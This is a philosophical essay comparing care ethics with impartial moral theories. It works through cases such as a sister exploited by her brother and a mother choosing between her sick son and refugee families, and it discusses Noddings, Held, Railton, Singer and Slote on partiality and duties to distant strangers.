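Suppose Joan, who is 58, has given up her job to look after her brother Martin, who has a spinal injury and cannot wash or cook for himself. She listens to him closely and has made his projects her own, and he thanks her warmly every evening. He has also spent most of her savings on himself and turned down a paid helper because he prefers Joan, and he discourages her from seeing friends. She is tired but thinks this is what good sisters do.

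Joan's attention, her commitment to Martin's projects and his thanks seem to supply all three parts of Noddings's caring relation. Bubeck could not dismiss Joan's work as mere service either, because Martin cannot do it himself. Care ethics alone offers no obvious grounds for condemning the arrangement.

Noddings could warn that Joan will wear herself out. But Joan may be strong enough to carry on for twenty years, and the warning protects her only because Martin needs her. Baier's test is more promising, because Martin relies on Joan's belief about good sisters, and she might abandon that belief if she saw how useful it is to him. But her trust passes the test if she already knows this and stays, as people who have learned from childhood to expect very little may well do.

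Care ethics itself provides good grounds for criticizing Martin. He is an adult who could attend to Joan but does not. Held could add that the relation lacks mutual autonomy, since Martin makes all the decisions about Joan's time.

But suppose Martin takes them to heart. He asks about Joan's day, sympathises when she is tired and encourages her to see her friends, but still keeps the money. The care between them has improved, yet he is still exploiting her. Joan is entitled to get her savings back and stop working for nothing, even if this hurts Martin and damages a relationship they both value. Held herself remarks that "Equitable caring is not necessarily better caring, it is fairer caring", which suggests that unfairness to a carer is a separate wrong.

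Gilligan comes closest to condemning it, because a woman at her third level counts herself among the people she must not hurt. The natural reason for Joan to count herself is that she matters as much as Martin does. Bubeck thinks such ideas arise within caring itself, because a carer with limited time has to weigh one person's needs against another's, and she tacitly relies on principles of equality and of minimising harm to do it. If so, care ethicists have to accept equality, though they don't have to borrow it from Kant. They can accept it without becoming impartialists, since Joan may have the same moral standing as Martin and still be right to help him before a stranger.

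### Four ways of combining care and justice

Most care ethicists now want both care and justice, and have proposed several ways of combining them. Held rejects assigning justice to public life and care to the home, because wives need protection from violent husbands and people who need welfare services need officials who listen. She also gives up her earlier idea that justice sets a minimum and care goes beyond it, because a baby's need for affection is as basic as its right not to be hit.

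Held now thinks that caring relations form the wider framework and that justice has its place inside it. Justice should usually have priority in courts, and care among friends. For instance, she thinks that someone who has merely lost his job may be best off with a payment he is entitled to and no social worker, while a man whose troubles go back to a neglected childhood may need someone who will get to know him. She concedes that care ethics may lack the theoretical resources for questions of justice, but she denies that impartiality is the foundation of morality as a whole. Her view is less helpful when we do not know which domain we are in. Joan's complaint about her savings could be a family matter or a legal one, and Held's comparison of morality to a tapestry does not help us decide which.

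Grace Clement, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, allows each ideal to correct the other. She argues that good care already requires autonomy. Carers should consent to what they do and keep some control over their lives, and they should help the people they look after to do the same. On this view, we can ask whether Joan is free to stop even if no court is involved. Clement concedes that care ethicists cannot fully describe good care without an ideal they had associated with liberal theories of justice, but she does not have to concede that impartial principles come first. If Joan says that she freely chose this, we would still need to know whether her upbringing had left her able to choose anything else.

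Sarah Clark Miller (2005) gives the obligation to care a Kantian foundation in *A Kantian Ethic of Care?*. She argues that all human beings sometimes have needs that they cannot meet alone and that threaten their ability to act in the world. Nobody could consistently want everyone to be indifferent to such needs, because this would mean wanting their own ruin. This applies even to a tough and wealthy adult who might say he would take the risk, since a policy of universal indifference would also have applied to him as a baby.

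Miller's duty to care requires action but not affection, so a mother exasperated by her child's tantrums can still fulfil it. Because Kant held that we have a duty to develop our own abilities, Miller concludes that carers must not seriously damage their own well-being or abandon their own projects. This limit applies directly to Joan, regardless of how useful she is to Martin. Men have the duty to care as much as women do.

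Miller concedes the most to impartialism. The obligation she defends holds for everyone and rests on a universal principle, and she says that even a father's duties to his own children do not always come before his duties to strangers. Care ethicists contribute a broader idea of agency, which includes feelings and relationships, and a better account of how we notice what people need. But she sets aside people who can never form or express aims of their own, so her account is least developed for people like Sesha, with whom Kittay began.

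Kittay, Tronto and Daniel Engster treat care as a matter of public justice. Kittay argues that society has a duty to support the people who do dependency work, since providing this support is a large part of what society is for. She thinks her daughter Sesha is entitled to more than equal opportunities and laws against discrimination, because these will never make Sesha self-supporting. Tronto would make meeting people's needs for care the highest social goal. Engster argues that each of us has relied on other people's care, so we cannot consistently refuse it to others who need it.

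Mendus warns against leaving public provision to compassion. People in need often want recognition of their just claims, not a stranger's sympathy, and she argues that some of the worst features of the Victorian Poor Law came from substituting compassion for justice. Governments can also praise care to avoid paying for it. In 1981, a British government paper on old age described the main sources of support for elderly people as "informal and voluntary", and Mendus observes that in practice this has meant women.

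Kittay avoids these dangers by making support an entitlement, but she thereby concedes that the claims of carers and dependants do not rest on anyone's affection for them. Under her principle, Joan and anyone else in her position would receive an income and regular time off. Joan would not have to show that Martin was the neediest person in town before she looked after him. An impartialist could also defend this arrangement by arguing that everyone's needs count equally and that people usually meet needs best when they can look after those close to them.

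## The reply that impartial morality already makes room for care

Impartialists can extend this argument to family life in general. If children do best when someone is devoted to them, a person who counts everyone's interests equally has good reason to want parents to favour their own children. This is the main impartialist answer to care ethics, and it accepts much of what care ethicists say about how to live. Even Godwin, who had told the rescuer to leave his own mother in the fire, later accepted a version of it. In 1801, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he recommended "individual attachments" because a man who lives among his family has many opportunities to give people small pleasures, which add up.

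### The two-level view

Kuhse, Singer and Rickard (1998) make this reply directly to care ethicists in *Reconciling Impartial Morality and a Feminist Ethic of Care*. They start from the fact that we reason both partially and impartially, and that the two ways of reasoning often seem to recommend opposite acts. Samuelsson (2015), in *Partisk vs. opartisk moral*, a Swedish reply to them, sets out the options they consider: there are two irreconcilable moralities, only one of the two ways of reasoning is really moral, or both are moral and the conflict between them is only apparent. Kuhse and colleagues find the first option too disturbing and the second too far from our basic intuitions, so they choose the third. They then assume that one way of reasoning must justify the other, and argue that impartial reasoning justifies partial reasoning.

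To explain how impartial morality makes room for care, Kuhse and colleagues borrow a distinction from R. M. Hare. At the *critical* level of moral thinking, we know all the facts and points of view, and our reasoning always gives the correct answer. In everyday life we lack the time, information and intelligence for this, and would make many mistakes if we tried. We do better to think at the *intuitive* level, where we rely on habits and dispositions. Kuhse and colleagues think it reasonable to suppose that people promote the impartial good better if they cultivate a habit of looking after those close to them.

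Suppose Miriam's six-year-old son, Daniel, is in hospital with pneumonia. He is out of danger but frightened, and he wants her to stay the night. Miriam is an interpreter, and a refugee centre across town has nobody else who speaks Tigrinya. If she went, four families could explain tonight, instead of tomorrow, what medicines they need. Suppose she would do more good at the centre, even counting Daniel's distress and her own worry. She stays because Daniel is scared and she is his mother.

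On the two-level view, Miriam need not compare Daniel with the four families. An impartial judge would look at her habits over many years. Suppose she spends a hundred evenings like this with people she loves, and each does 10 units of good. On five of them, she could have done 14 units elsewhere. If she always stays, the total is 1,000. If she stopped each time to work out where she was most useful, she would gain 20 units over those five evenings. But the people she loves would notice that she was always half ready to leave. If this reduced the value of each of the other ninety-five evenings from 10 to 9, she would lose 95 units, and her total would fall to 925. By being a devoted mother, Miriam does more good in the long run, although she does less than she could on five evenings.

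Kantians can give a similar answer without adding up benefits. Bramer, in *The Importance of Personal Relationships in Kantian Moral Theory*, argues, against Held, that Kant's theory is impartial but still requires us to give friends and family special treatment because of their relationships with us.

### Have the critics confused two questions?

Baron (1991), in *Impartiality and friendship*, thinks that critics of impartiality have, to a considerable extent, failed to distinguish the levels at which someone might recommend it. Where they fail to do so, she says, the disagreement is about words and the criticism fails. For example, a critic might say that no decent mother would sit by her son's bed comparing his needs with those of four families. That objection counts against using impartiality to plan the evening, but not against using it to decide which habits mothers should have.

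Some impartialists did hold the view the critics attack, though. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote that a utilitarian must think it always wrong for a man knowingly to do anything except what he believes will most promote universal happiness. On that view, Miriam has to go. Baron herself accepts that some disagreements remain once we separate the levels.

### Railton's two husbands

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) says that Sidgwick was "uncharacteristically confused" on this point. Railton is a consequentialist, so he judges acts by how much good they bring about, and he thinks a consequentialist can be a loving husband. He compares two men.

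Railton describes a man, John, who is very good to his wife, Anne. When a friend remarks on this, John explains that people should help each other when they are well placed to do so. He says he knows Anne's needs better than anyone else does, and that helping her is no great burden because he is so fond of her. Railton thinks Anne might reasonably be hurt to hear this, because John seems to regard her, and even his affection for her, from a distance.

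Juan, asked the same thing about his wife, says, "I love Linda. I even like her." Only when the friend presses him about needier people does he say that the world is better when people can have relationships like theirs, and that people who try to save the world by themselves burn out. He adds that you can't always put family first.

Railton calls someone like Juan a *sophisticated consequentialist*. Such a person wants his life as a whole to do as much good as it can, but he does not think he has to make each decision by calculating. His motives meet a *counterfactual condition*: he seldom acts in order to do what is right, but he would try to live differently if he thought his life morally indefensible. Railton compares him to a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. A coach advises the player to think about the play instead, and he comes to love tennis for its own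 sake. He would have stopped following the advice if his game had not improved, but his love of tennis is still genuine.

In Railton's example, Juan and Linda work in different places and normally meet every other week. One week she sounds low, so he makes an extra trip. He knows that giving the fare to Oxfam would help dig a well in a drought-stricken village and would do more good, even counting Linda's unhappiness and his guilt. Railton concludes that Juan acts wrongly, but that he should perhaps have exactly the character that leads him to make the trip. If he were less devoted to Linda, he might become cynical and self-centred and do less good for anyone. By the same reasoning, Miriam acts wrongly in staying with Daniel, though she is right to be the kind of mother who stays.

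The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this verdict on particular acts is counterintuitive. Railton answers that calling an act wrong in this sense means only that a better one was available. He also suggests that we are reacting to the sort of man who could stay at home and write the cheque, since he might be too distant or righteous to appeal to us. This may explain why we like Juan. But many people would say that Miriam *owes* it to Daniel to stay, and they are judging what she does this evening as well as her character.

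An impartialist can avoid Railton's verdict by judging Miriam's act by a rule. On Hooker's view, she acts rightly if the rules that would do the most good, impartially assessed, tell parents to stay with frightened children. Railton rejects such theories because following the best rules could be disastrous when other people do not accept them, but Miriam's case carries no such risk. The two-level view is strongest if it combines Hooker's verdict on Miriam's act with Railton's account of her motives, so that she can act directly out of love and also do the right thing.

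### One thought too many

Bernard Williams discussed Charles Fried's example of a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams says that if the man thinks that she is his wife *and* that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, he has "one thought too many", and that she might have hoped the first thought would be enough.

This is a powerful objection to John, but it does not apply to Miriam, who thinks only that Daniel is frightened and needs her. An act can be permissible for reasons the person doing it never thinks of, so the example does not show that saving one's wife needs no further justification.

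A critic may doubt that Miriam could go on thinking like this if she accepted the theory, since a night spent sitting up in a hospital would give her time to wonder whether she should be somewhere else. Railton replies that people move between more and less personal points of view all the time, and that a little distance is often good for those they love. It may help an overprotective husband, or a parent who greatly favours one child. Railton sees no reason why Linda should mind that Juan has thought about how their marriage fits into the wider world.

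Williams also thought that consequentialism was in serious trouble if its followers would do better not to use it in large parts of their lives. Railton replies by imagining a demon who punishes humanity unless everyone thinks like a Kantian. Consequentialists would then have good reason to become Kantians, but this would not show that consequentialism was false. Railton is right that a true theory might be a bad one to use in making decisions. However, people who say that morality is basically impartial usually want their theory to guide us, and it can hardly do so in the parts of life where we do better not to think about it.

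### Does Daniel matter only as a means?

Care ethicists may complain that the two-level view allows Miriam to favour Daniel only because doing so is useful to people in general. He then seems to matter as a means to the general good. One answer, which utilitarianism.net's *The Alienation Objection* calls the subsumption strategy, is that utilitarian motives can include direct concern for particular people. The general good is made up of the good of individuals, including Daniel's, so a mother who wants the general good can want her son to be happy for his own sake.

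Railton adds that happiness is not the only thing worth having for its own sake. His list also includes knowledge, autonomy and solidarity. He points out that a friend is not a tool for producing an abstract value called friendship, which answers the charge that Daniel is merely a means.

The value of a mother's company does not explain why Miriam should give special weight to her *own* relationship with Daniel. Suppose two of the refugees at the centre have children in the same hospital, and the staff will not let them in because nobody can explain who they are. If Miriam left Daniel for the night, she could bring both mothers to their children. If a mother's company is simply a good thing we should promote, two cases of it are better than one, and she should go. Yet it would be strange if the value of mothers sitting with their sick children required Miriam to leave hers.

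Rule-based impartialists do better than Railton here. They can say that parents who were always ready to leave their own child's bedside to be with two other people would make their children insecure, so the best rule lets Miriam stay. This is probably true. But their explanation is about the effects of a rule on children in general, while Miriam would say she stays because Daniel is her son.

### When the facts change

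Samuelsson thinks that he has duties to his children because of his relationship to them. If he explained these duties by saying that accepting them was the most efficient way to produce welfare, he would sound rather odd, and he would have to give them up if somebody showed him a more efficient way. For example, if Miriam's calculating spoiled each of the other evenings in her hundred by less than about a fifth of a unit, she would do more good as a calculator, and an impartial judge would stop approving of her devotion.

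Railton replies that "contingency is not expendability". A friendship that fades when one friend moves abroad may still have been genuine. In his example of a married couple, Juan's commitment to Linda depends partly on his moral principles, but many people want a husband or wife with principles. Railton says that anyone who thinks this dependence spoils the marriage has to show how.

In *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue that the conditions governing a relationship help determine what kind of relationship it is, so Railton cannot solve the problem just by giving consequentialists better motives. Most of us would hesitate to call a colleague a friend if he had enjoyed having lunch with us for years but would drop us the day we left the firm, even if he never thought about the firm over lunch. Railton accepts in a footnote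 that it probably matters what a commitment is contingent on. Linda may be glad that Juan would leave her if she took up torture, but she has less reason to be glad that he would leave her if it did enough good for people she has never met.

Still, almost everybody's commitments have limits. If a thousand people would die because Juan visited Linda, she would presumably want him to stay away. Some changes in the facts would also change what we think parents owe their children. If we discovered that children grew up happier and kinder in good nurseries than with their parents, a father who kept his daughter at home might start to look selfish. The harder case for the two-level view is if Daniel needs his mother, Miriam, as much as ever but interpreters become very scarce. An impartial judge might then withdraw his approval even though nothing has changed between mother and son.

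We may already live in a world like that. Susan Wolf wrote in 1982 that the happiness we and our neighbours gain from our leading rounded lives is "pathetically small" beside what we could do for the sick and the starving, though she was writing more about hobbies and interests than about children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, have made large sacrifices of comfort, and often of relationships and personal happiness. Railton says that better public institutions would achieve more than individuals can alone, and would leave people freer to live their own lives. But if the case for parental devotion rests on its results, someone has to show that they are better than the results of the alternatives. Kuhse and colleagues offer a reasonable guess about this, but most parents are surely more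 certain of what they owe their children than anyone could be of that guess.

### The option that Kuhse, Singer and Rickard left out

Samuelsson's main criticism is that Kuhse and colleagues, having decided that partial and impartial thinking are both genuinely moral, assume that one must rest on the other. He suggests that neither has to. We could test both by standards that are neither partial nor impartial, such as whether our judgments are consistent, rest on correct information and fit our considered intuitions. Partial judgments might pass these tests without support from impartial ones.

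One of Samuelsson's tests is universality: I must allow other people whatever partiality I allow myself. He is happy for other parents to put their children first, but would not accept nepotism, partly because he does not want to suffer from it himself. This overlooks children whose parents are poor or dead. They lose a great deal when other parents favour their own, and might be no more willing to accept it than a job applicant is to accept nepotism. Kuhse and colleagues have a better explanation, which is that parental care generally does far more good than nepotism.

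Samuelsson is nevertheless right that their argument by elimination fails. He does not claim to have shown that impartialism is false, and he admits that perhaps we should reject his strong intuitions about his children.

Care ethicists can take up his suggestion by recognising impartial reasons too. B. C. Postow's *Care Ethics and Impartial Reasons* (2008) addresses this topic, drawing on Held, Friedman, Railton and W. D. Ross. Ross's list of basic duties offers a model. Miriam would have one basic reason to comfort Daniel and another to help the four families, and neither would derive from the other. Her reason to stay might be stronger tonight, but if the centre were on fire and only she could tell people how to get out, she should go. This model fits our judgments about such cases well, but it doesn't explain how strong each reason is, which the two-level view at least tries to do.

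### Different principles for different domains

We might instead give each kind of moral thinking its own area of life. The economist John Quiggin proposes this in a November 2026 blog post, *Care ethics for people, consequentialism for governments, deontology for judges*. He thinks it impossibly demanding, and literally inhuman, to ask people to sacrifice their families for slightly greater benefits to distant strangers. He therefore argues that individuals should follow an ethic of care, which he takes largely from Noddings. Governments should choose policies by their consequences for everyone, and judges should follow a form of deontology, applying the law without looking for the best outcome in each case. On this scheme, Miriam stays with Daniel, while the minister who pays for interpreters treats the refugees' children and her own as equally important.

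Quiggin does not think the domains are independent. He wants to derive impartial politics from personal care by extending our concern for our neighbours to their neighbours, and so on to everybody. This reverses the argument of Kuhse and colleagues. He admits that he has not worked out the derivation. The obvious difficulty is that concern usually weakens with distance. If it halved at each step, a person five steps away would count for one thirty-second as much as I do. To reach impartial politics, Quiggin needs a reason why concern should not weaken at all, and the natural reason is that everyone matters equally.

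He also concedes that the boundaries are blurred. A lawyer who commented on the post pointed out that judges need to consider consequences, since legal rules are often unclear and the law has to develop. The law may require a judge deciding where a child should live to consider what that particular child needs, which takes the kind of attention that Noddings describes.

Suppose now that Miriam runs the city's interpreting service and is on call tonight. We have to decide whether she should choose as a mother or as a public official. If we decide by which arrangement would do the most good, we return to the two-level view. If we decide by what her relationships require, we make care basic, as Held does. Perhaps we can appeal instead to what Miriam has agreed to do. She took the job and people rely on her, so she should find someone to cover for her, and if she can't, she may have to go. This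 seems sensible, but it doesn't help when nobody has agreed to anything. For example, when Miriam votes on whether to move money from Daniel's school to the refugee centre, she is a private person deciding a public question, and Quiggin's scheme doesn't settle whether she should vote as a mother or as a legislator.

### What is left to disagree about

An impartialist and a care ethicist may both want Miriam to stay, and to stay out of love, but they disagree about why she should. The care ethicist thinks that being Daniel's mother gives her a special reason directly, while the impartialist thinks it does so only because it is good, counting everyone equally, that mothers have such reasons. In *Does Friendship Give Us Non-Derivative Partial Reasons?*, Reisner (2008) suggests that we cannot settle whether ethics is partial or impartial by analysing what a reason is, and have to argue about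 ethics itself.

Baker and Maguire argue in *The Alienation Objection to Consequentialism* that if ideals such as friendship have real authority over us, and sometimes require us not to do the most good, they are counterexamples to consequentialism unless consequentialists can explain that authority or explain it away. Care ethicists also have to explain why being someone's mother gives a person special reasons while belonging to the same race does not. They can point to what goes on between a mother and her child, but they still need to say which relationships are valuable enough to count.

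Impartialists and care ethicists also disagree about a few practical matters. Lange (2022) distinguishes partiality that morality permits from partiality that it requires. Suppose Miriam goes to the refugee centre, helps the four families, and comes back in the morning to find that Daniel cried for most of the night. Railton would say that she did the right thing, though he might worry about her character if she found it easy. A rule-based impartialist would say that she did wrong if the best rules require parents to stay, but not if they merely permit it. Many care ethicists would say that Daniel had a claim on her that the four families lacked, and that she should apologise to him.

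## Care for strangers and the charge of favouritism

If Daniel has a claim on Miriam that the four refugee families lack, care ethicists still have to say what she owes the families, and what any of us owes to people we will never meet. Noddings wrote in *Caring*, "I am not obliged to care for starving children in Africa". Other care ethicists objected, and she later changed part of her view.

### Circles and chains

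Noddings pictures each of us at the centre of concentric circles. In the innermost circle, we care for people because we love them. The next contains people we have some personal regard for, such as colleagues, and what we do for them depends on how we feel, what they expect and what the relationship requires. Beyond these circles are people we have not met. *Chains* of relation connect some of them to people we already care for. Our daughter's future husband is a stranger now, but we are prepared to care for him because we love her. A teacher has a similar link to her future students.

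Other strangers turn up without any chain linking them to the carer. Noddings thinks such a person has "an enormous claim on me", because she cannot tell in advance what he will need. She admits that a caring person dreads him and would rather a stray teenager did not appear at the front door. If he does appear, the carer has to receive him as an individual. Noddings thinks the rancher in John Steinbeck's *The Red Pony* becomes a worse person by turning an old man away. Her early view therefore demands quite a lot on behalf of strangers who arrive at the door, but very little on behalf of those who cannot get there.

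### The argument from completion

Noddings treats the two kinds of stranger differently because she thinks the cared-for has to contribute to a caring relation. Her argument can be set out like this:

1. I am obliged to care for someone only if my care can be completed in him, which means that he can respond to it and I can receive his response.
2. I cannot receive a response from a starving child in Africa while I stay at home.
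3. If I went to him, I would abandon people I am already obliged to care for.
4. I must not abandon them.
5. So I am not obliged to care for the starving child.

She adds that I may still choose to do something for him.

If "care for" means direct, personal care, the conclusion is hard to dispute, since nobody can care in person for every hungry child. But people can send money without leaving home. To show that I need not send any, Noddings would have to add that I have no obligations to people I cannot care for in person. In *Caring*, she supports this mainly by criticising caring-about as "too easy". She says I can send five dollars to hunger relief and feel satisfied without knowing whether it bought food, guns or a politician's new Cadillac. This is a good reason to find out where the money goes, but it hardly shows that someone who has found out has no obligation to give.

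The first premise is doubtful too. A nurse at a feeding centre can see the child respond, and donations pay her wages, so care can be completed in the child even though the donor never sees the response. Noddings has to say that it matters whether I, the donor, receive the response myself. If the feeding centre set up a video link and the child waved at me, then on her criterion I might become obliged to help him, though neither his hunger nor my means would have changed. Noddings does say that we cannot escape obligation by refusing to enter relations, because our common humanity puts us in "potential relation" with everyone, but that would include the child in Africa.

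Noddings's point about abandoning people is much better. She thinks that anyone who tries to care for everybody ends up only talking about care, and that universal love is an illusion. This is surely right about time and affection, which run out quickly, but less convincing about a well-off person's money.

### Parochialism and cronyism

Tronto and Fiona Robinson, who works on care and international relations, criticised Noddings for putting nearby people first. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such critics worry that her view excuses privileged carers from thinking about why living standards differ so much between countries. In *Moral Boundaries*, Tronto recalls wondering during the American war in Southeast Asia how her fellow citizens could accept such serious injustice. Cassidy's *Starving Children in Africa* (2005) quotes Noddings and treats global poverty as a moral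 crisis for citizens of rich countries.

Noddings's criteria also distribute obligations in an odd way. A woman in an expensive suburb rarely meets anyone who is starving, so few starving people can call on her. A woman in a refugee camp meets them all day, so she has far more obligations, even though she has fewer resources to meet them. Noddings recognises part of this danger when she says that an overstretched carer may retreat to a manageable world, but becomes a worse person if the retreat turns into a flight from people who need her. This warning applies to someone who moves to the suburb to avoid the poor, but not to someone who grew up there and has never thought about them.

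Friedman and Tronto also worry that care ethics permits cronyism. Suppose an official has to award a building contract and his brother is bidding. He sees his brother every week, knows how badly the firm is doing and would see his relief at winning. He knows the other bidders only as names on a form. Noddings could say that the official should imagine them as people he might come to care for, and that ordinary rules of office help him treat them decently. But she does not think such rules are decisive in a crisis, and the situation may well be a crisis if the brother is about to go bankrupt.

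*Towards a feminist international ethics* (Hutchings, 2000) describes feminist critics who ask how a morality based on existing relationships could apply to strangers, and how it could condemn a practice that oppresses women if the people who follow that practice regard it as care. For example, a mother who keeps her daughter out of school to prepare her for marriage may be attentive and loving. To object on the daughter's behalf, an outsider seems to need a standard that does not come from that family's relationships.

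### Ms. A and the barricade

One of Noddings's own stories in *Caring* strengthens the charge of favouritism. Ms. A was a graduate student in the late 1960s. Jim, the only Black student in her class, spoke of injustice, his growing despair and "going to the barricade". Ms. A thought he was clearly right and was nearly in tears. She then asked herself what she would do if there were fighting. Her father was a bigot, and her Aunt Phoebe said she would die if a Black person touched her. But her father had shared her delight in a new bicycle, and Phoebe had stayed up half the night altering her prom dress. Ms. A decided she would stand beside them. She would curse them and try to bring peace, but she would fight to protect them. If she found Jim in her sights, she would recognise him and "pass on to some other target".

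Noddings does not treat this decision as a moral failure. She calls it "agonized fulfillment", and says that people must do everything they can to prevent such a fight. She then asks what Ms. A would do if her relatives began the violence. Ms. A first answers that they would never do that, and Noddings thinks that years of living with them entitle her to say so. If they had been getting worse, Ms. A would probably have noticed and become partly estranged from them. She would then protect Jim in whatever way hurt her relatives least. If they attacked without warning, she would defend him. She also would not support a loved one who set up an Auschwitz. The charge that she would back her family whatever they did would therefore be unfair.

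Noddings puts much weight on who starts the violence, and she stresses that Jim chose to go to the barricade. Yet Jim was responding to cruelty that Black people already suffered, so it seems arbitrary to treat his resistance as the start of the violence. Ms. A's confidence in her relatives is also weaker evidence than Noddings suggests, because it rests on their kindness to a white girl in their own family. Aunt Phoebe's remarks about Black people are a better guide to how she might treat Jim.

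The "other target" is even more troubling. Ms. A spares Jim because she knows him, but the next person on his side of the barricade presumably has just as good a cause and may also be somebody's father. Most of us would understand a woman who refused to shoot her own father, and an impartialist could too. But refusing to shoot him does not commit her to shooting people he has helped to wrong. Noddings lists retreat among the options care would lead Ms. A to consider, and it is hard to see why she should not retreat rather than fire at strangers.

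### What Noddings changed

Noddings (1999), in *Two Concepts of Caring*, a reply to Slote, admits that she had paid too little attention to caring-about. She now thinks it may be the foundation of justice, and often the only form of care we can give. She also worries about people who care only for their own, because this kind of care can become pathological and make its recipients selfish. She still ranks direct care first. Her example of the opposite fault is Dickens's Mrs Jellyby, who is so busy with faraway people that she overlooks the misery in her own house, and whose efforts don't help them either. Noddings values caring-about because it helps create conditions in which somebody can care for the people concerned, so she thinks those who care about others must follow through and check that this happens.

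Noddings developed her account of caring about others in *Starting at Home* (2002). She begins with the best homes, rather than with the state as political philosophers usually do, and asks what a society could learn from them. According to Hamington's review of the book, also titled *Starting at home*, she thinks we learn to care about others by being cared for and by caring for people ourselves. When we want to care for someone and cannot, we care about them instead, and our sense of justice grows from this. She also came to accept a stronger obligation to care about distant people. This gives the starving child a claim that he lacked in her 1984 account, but explaining how we acquire a sense of justice does not establish how much we owe him.

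Noddings comes closest to an answer in a later article discussing Peter Singer's claim that people in rich societies do something seriously wrong if they give less than 1 per cent of their income to relieve the worst poverty. She shares his wish to help but rejects the standard. She asks how she should choose between starving children in Darfur, girls forced into marriage in India and children with asthma in American cities. Families also face emergencies, such as a parent who needs assisted living or a dog that needs an operation. The hundreds of dollars spent on the dog might save a child's life in Africa, but Noddings thinks the two cases are not comparable, because the owner took personal responsibility for the dog when she brought it home.

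These considerations support exceptions to Singer's rule more than they refute it. A family that has just paid for a grandmother's nursing home may have nothing to spare, but many families have no such expense. Finding it hard to choose between good causes is no reason to give to none of them. A dog owner is responsible for her dog, but it doesn't follow that the dog's life should outweigh a child's.

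Noddings would prefer governments to take over the duty, and says that many people would accept an extra 1 per cent in tax to fund it. Governments can make steadier commitments than families can. They can also help to set up circles of care where people are suffering, and so learn what those people need. She adds that a tax would relieve caring people of the anguish of hearing about more misery than they can respond to. But the tax is an odd answer to her complaint about universal rules, since a tax collector would pay less attention than Singer's donor to particular circumstances, such as whether the dog was ill. The proposal also leaves open what individuals should do while their government does nothing. If they need only vote for the tax, starving children may go without help until it is introduced.

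### Slote on the pond and the famine

Singer argued in 1972 that if you ought to ruin your clothes to save a child drowning in a shallow pond, you ought to give up a similar amount to save a child dying far away. Slote tries to resist this conclusion without denying that distant people have claims on us. In *The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (2007), he holds roughly that an act is wrong if it reflects a lack of fully developed empathic concern for others. People with normal empathy respond more strongly to a child they can see drowning than to one they merely know is starving. Someone who walks past the pond therefore shows a greater lack of empathy than someone who throws away an appeal for famine relief, and acts more wrongly. Slote thinks we ought to give distant people substantial help, but that morality does not require us to give until we are nearly as poor as they are.

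Slote's account fits most people's reactions to the two cases very well. But our feelings are a doubtful guide to what we owe others, because our empathy depends on many things that seem morally unimportant, such as whether a person is like us. A photograph of one child may move us more than a report about ten thousand. Aunt Phoebe, similarly, presumably felt a great deal for her niece but very little for Jim.

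Slote can answer that he means *fully developed* empathy, and that Aunt Phoebe's falls far short of this. He then has to explain why a fully empathic person would overcome the tendency to feel less for people of another race but not the tendency to feel less for people she cannot see. He could reply that psychologists find the second tendency even in mature and kind people. This may be true, but such people have had racial prejudices too. We cannot decide which gaps in our empathy are faults by appealing to empathy alone.

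The difficulty is clearer if I see a child drowning on a screen, a thousand miles away, and can release a float by pressing a button. I probably feel almost as much empathy as I would at the pond. If the picture fails but the button still works, my empathy may fade, but it would still be monstrous to walk away. Slote could say that an empathic person would keep thinking of the child after the picture had gone. But the same seems true of an empathic person who has read about a famine and put down the newspaper.

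### Care across borders

Held and Robinson start from relationships that already exist between rich and poor countries. Robinson describes a global order structured so that differences between people are used to exclude and dominate some of them. She thinks philosophers' preoccupation with independence and self-determination has encouraged a "culture of neglect", and that universal principles have rarely moved anyone to relieve real suffering. She proposes a *critical* ethics of care, which would examine how people in different countries actually depend on one another. She doubts anyone can eliminate poverty, but hopes this approach will motivate people better than talk of a common humanity.

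In *Care and Justice in a Global Context*, Held (2004) writes that care ethics is beginning to change how scholars of global politics understand our responsibilities. She would like states to cooperate more and dominate less, and expects a good deal from non-governmental organisations that care for people across borders. Sara Ruddick illustrates how personal care can spread with the mothers of people who "disappeared" under the Argentine dictatorship. They began by looking for their own sons and daughters, and according to Hutchings, their movement gradually took up the cause of harmed children elsewhere. Ruddick thinks the mothers understood other people's suffering through their own, and denies that they had become impartial.

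The mothers show that partial love can lead to concern for strangers, though Ms. A's family shows that it need not. We cannot say that the mothers' love developed well and Aunt Phoebe's badly unless we already think that strangers matter.

Basing duties on dependence has a further difficulty. A man who wears a cheap shirt has some connection with the woman who sewed it, and if her factory is dangerous, he may owe her something. But the people in greatest need may be subsistence farmers who have hardly any dealings with him. Alegría argues that moral obligations rest only on relational properties, through degrees of interdependence, and that this supports obligations to distant people as well as near ones. If so, the farmers' claim on the man would seem weaker than the seamstress's, even if they are much hungrier. Held avoids this result because she wants some caring concern for all human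 beings, whether or not they have dealings with us.

Care ethicists also connect us with some people who do not yet exist. Noddings's chains of relation extend to a teacher's future students and to a child conceived by two people who love each other. Virginia Held hopes that caring relations between countries will help people look after their environments together and improve their children's lives. In both cases, future people matter partly through their ties to people alive now. Someone born three centuries from now cannot respond to anything I do, so Noddings's original criteria would not oblige me to care for her.

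### Subsidiarity and the dependency principle

Engster takes a wide view of who should receive care but prefers that local people provide it. His *principle of subsidiarity*, that care should be as local and personal as possible, concerns who should provide the care. It gives a rich country a reason to pay for a foreign village's own nurse instead of flying one in, but no reason to keep the money at home. An impartialist could easily accept the principle, because a local nurse will usually speak the language and know the families.

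Collins replaces the tie between particular people with a more general idea of dependence. On her *dependency principle*, you have a responsibility to fulfil someone's interest if three conditions hold:

1. The interest is important and nobody has fulfilled it.
2. You are capable of fulfilling it.
3. Doing so would not cost too much.

The first condition excludes trivial wants, and Collins thinks needs generally make stronger demands than other interests. It does not matter whose interest it is. A hungry child in another country depends on me in this sense if I can feed him, even if neither of us knows the other exists.

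The second condition applies to groups as well as individuals. A review of Collins's *The Core of Care Ethics* states the principle in terms of whoever is "well placed or best placed" to help, which allows for some division of labour. Parents are usually best placed to comfort their own children, while a government may be best placed to run a vaccination programme. But sometimes many people are well placed to help, as when any of a million households could pay for the same operation. Each could wait for another to pay, unless they have a duty to organise themselves.

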